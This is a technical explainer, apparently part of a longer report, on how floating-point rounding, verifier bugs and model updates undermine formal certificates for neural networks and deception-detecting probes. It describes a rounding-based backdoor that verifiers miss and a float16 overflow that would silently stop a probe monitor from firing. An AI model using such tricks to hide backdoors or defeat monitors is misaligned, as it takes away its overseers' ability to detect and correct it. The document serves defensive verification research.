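Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The sum 256 + 1 − 256 is 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first. On graphics cards, the order often depends on the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different hidden states when a service is busy.

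Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can make a certificate false, using a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers with exact fractions. On ordinary 32-bit classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for extremely small regions. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and made the output layer subtract the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers can erase the small differences between classes. The classifier's accuracy barely fell, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates became provably false. The same change made 7.9% of the certificates for a photograph classifier false.

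Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to hide a backdoor. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and switches the network between normal and harmful behaviour depending on the result. One of their networks was 98% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.1% accurate in 32-bit, and all eight verifiers they tested missed the backdoor. Another was 98% accurate when a graphics card processed images in batches of ten but 0.1% accurate when it processed them singly. The verifiers detected that backdoor.

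Both attacks require control of the weights, so they matter to a regulator or customer who receives a model and its certificate from somebody else. A developer who trusts the weights mostly has to worry about ordinary noise.

### Probe scores under numerical noise

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) measured this noise in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each model with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in 32-bit arithmetic and in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16. The 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, detected positive film reviews or spam text messages. They read hidden states at four depths, at the end of the prompt or at the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token.

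In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved the hidden state vector at the end of the prompt by about 1% of the vector's length in the two larger models and 0.5% in Gemma. In float16, which has three more bits of precision, the shift was about an eighth as large. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was zero or less than a millionth of the vector's length.

To see how often this changes a decision, Khatri applied the same final-layer probes to pairs of runs that differed in batch size, number format or both:

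| Token the probe reads | Correlation between the two runs' scores | Verdicts that flip | Flips when the generated text matched | Flips when it differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 1.000 | 0.08% | – | – |
| 5th generated token | 0.990 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.978 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.961 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

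Most verdict flips happen because the model writes a different reply. When the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error decides between them, and the replies diverge from there. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of cases. A certificate about one reply may therefore not cover the reply that the same model later gives to the same prompt. Khatri suggests using software whose results don't depend on batch size, or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before applying the probe. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts.

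The rates may be higher for deception probes. Film reviews and spam are easy to classify, so few scores lie near the threshold, and busy services use much larger batches than 16.

In float16, Gemma's hidden states exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504, and every entry from the middle layers onwards became "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, the comparison "score > c" is then false, so a monitor that relies on it would never fire. A proof about real numbers would not reveal this failure.

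### The safety margin

A certificate can allow for noise by leaving a gap below the threshold. Let h be the exact hidden state and ĥ the one the computer produces, and suppose they differ by at most a fraction ρ of the length of h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w·ĥ − w·h| ≤ ρ·‖w‖·‖h‖.

If ‖h‖ is at most H throughout the region R, and rounding in the probe's own calculation adds at most r, the verifier has to prove

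w·h(x) + b ≤ c − ρ·‖w‖·H − r for every x in R.

Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 entries of size about 1, so H is 64, and the probe's weights have size 0.02, so ‖w‖ is 1.28. With ρ = 1% and r negligible, the margin is 0.82. Subtracting the margin lowers a threshold of 2.2 (a probability of 90%) to a target of 1.38 (80%). Noise in a random direction would typically move the score by only about 0.013, which is consistent with the small number of flips at the prompt, but a proof has to allow for noise that points directly along w.

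The 1% is also a typical value, whereas a proof needs a limit for every input in R. Murray derives such limits for feed-forward networks. If u is the largest relative error of one operation, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most

γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1

times the sum of their absolute values, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. For n = 4,096, γ_n is 0.00024 in 32-bit arithmetic, 6.4 in float16 and about 8.6 million in bfloat16. The 16-bit limits are useless. Graphics cards usually keep the running total in 32 bits even when the inputs have 16, which would bring the error for one sum below half a percent, but a proof would still have to carry that error through every later layer. Murray's theory also excludes smooth functions such as the exponentials in attention.

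For now, the margin for a language model has to come from measurements on a sample of prompts, so the final guarantee is probabilistic even if the proof about real numbers covers the whole region.

The alternative is to verify the rounded calculation itself. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can specify the number format, and Roy and colleagues added a separate type, "real", that lets a user explicitly permit the verifier to ignore rounding. But the model file doesn't contain enough detail about how the software performs each operation, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out, so some researchers verify the program's C code instead. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of running networks to need strong assumptions, ideally a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. A developer who wants certificates would do well to serve the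 model with a fixed order of operations, even if it runs more slowly.

### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and they sometimes give wrong answers. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT came fourth overall, and about 3% of its answers were wrong. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, many caused by a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof would lead someone to trust an unsafe model.

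Using a small network does little to prevent verifier errors. The classifiers in safeNLP have a single hidden layer, yet NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors and nnenum made 54 of its errors on the boxes around embedded questions there.

False proofs are hard to catch because somebody has to know a counterexample that the tool missed. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench to help detect them. It has 60 queries, some with planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Vibecheck settled 53 queries without an error. NeuralSAT got 27 right and 8 wrong. α,β-CROWN got 59 right and 1 wrong, which was its only error in the main track.

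Rounding also makes it harder to say what counts as an error. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output is a clear violation, it counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output misses being a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. This would apply to a computed score of 1.99995 from a probe whose score must stay below 2. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software rounds too, so an input very close to the boundary may still land on the wrong side.

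### Verifiers that write out proofs

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) states that proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible. A more practical approach is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check.

For example, suppose the property is that the score of the two-neuron network from the first section never exceeds 2.5. If both neurons pass their inputs through, the score is 2·x1, so a violation needs 2·x1 > 2.5. But doubling the bound x1 ≤ 1 gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, which is a contradiction. For this case, the proof only has to record the multiplier 2. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution. The whole proof is a tree of cases with multipliers for each, and the checker only confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right.

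The verifier Marabou produces proofs of this kind. Its built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, which can introduce errors, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a more reliable checker written in the language Imandra. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combine Marabou with a logic solver and write the proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. Their tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests. They say only a handful of verifiers produce proofs.

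The main obstacle is that proofs take up a lot of memory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that verifiers have to switch off some of their optimisations to write proofs. It proposes proving the property for a smaller network and proving that its possible outputs include all of the original's. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove steps that the final argument doesn't need, which shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

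A proof about a transformer would also have to justify every linear bound on a product or an exponential. This is easy for products, but exponentials need more care with rounding. A checked proof still applies only to the model described in the query. If that description uses real numbers, the developer also needs the safety margin.

### Certificates after the model changes

Developers keep changing their models by quantising them (storing the weights with fewer bits), fine-tuning them on new data, or adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model for one purpose. Each of these changes alters the function that the verifier analysed.

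A query that compares the old and new versions can sometimes save the certificate. If the old probe score is at most c − δ throughout R, and the new score is always within δ of the old one, the new score is at most c. The verifier should analyse the two versions together. Suppose the old network computes 3·x and the new one 3.01·x, with x between −1 and 1. Separate intervals allow the outputs to differ by 6.01, but since both networks receive the same x, the true difference is at most 0.01. The same idea works layer by layer:

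W′h′ − Wh = W(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h′.

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the new weights. If the weights change only slightly, the bound on the difference can be much tighter than a bound on either score.

VNN-LIB 2.0 has a keyword, "isomorphic-to", for two networks with the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues give retraining and quantisation as its intended uses. The 2026 competition included 50 such queries about pairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38. Those networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. In a language model, the difference between the two networks would pass through dozens of attention layers, and the bound on it would loosen there as other bounds do.

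| Change | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Quantised weights | Compare the two versions |
| Light fine-tuning, or an adapter merged into the weights | Compare, if the weights change little |
| Extensive retraining | Probably start again |
| Any change only in layers above the probe | Nothing for texts supplied in full; a new proof for claims about the model's replies |
| New system prompt | Start again, unless R already includes it |
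| Different architecture | Start again |

A new system prompt changes the input but not the weights. The system prompt normally comes first, so it affects the hidden state of every later token. A developer who expects to edit it could include the planned versions in R from the start, but this would make the proof harder.

Small changes also add up. If the original proof left a margin of 0.5 and each update can move the score by up to 0.1, five updates can use up the whole margin. Comparing each new version directly with the original avoids adding these limits together, but this helps only if the updates partly cancel.

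A successful comparison doesn't show that the probe's score still tracks deception. The developer therefore has to retest the probe on labelled examples from the new model after every update, even if the old certificate still holds.
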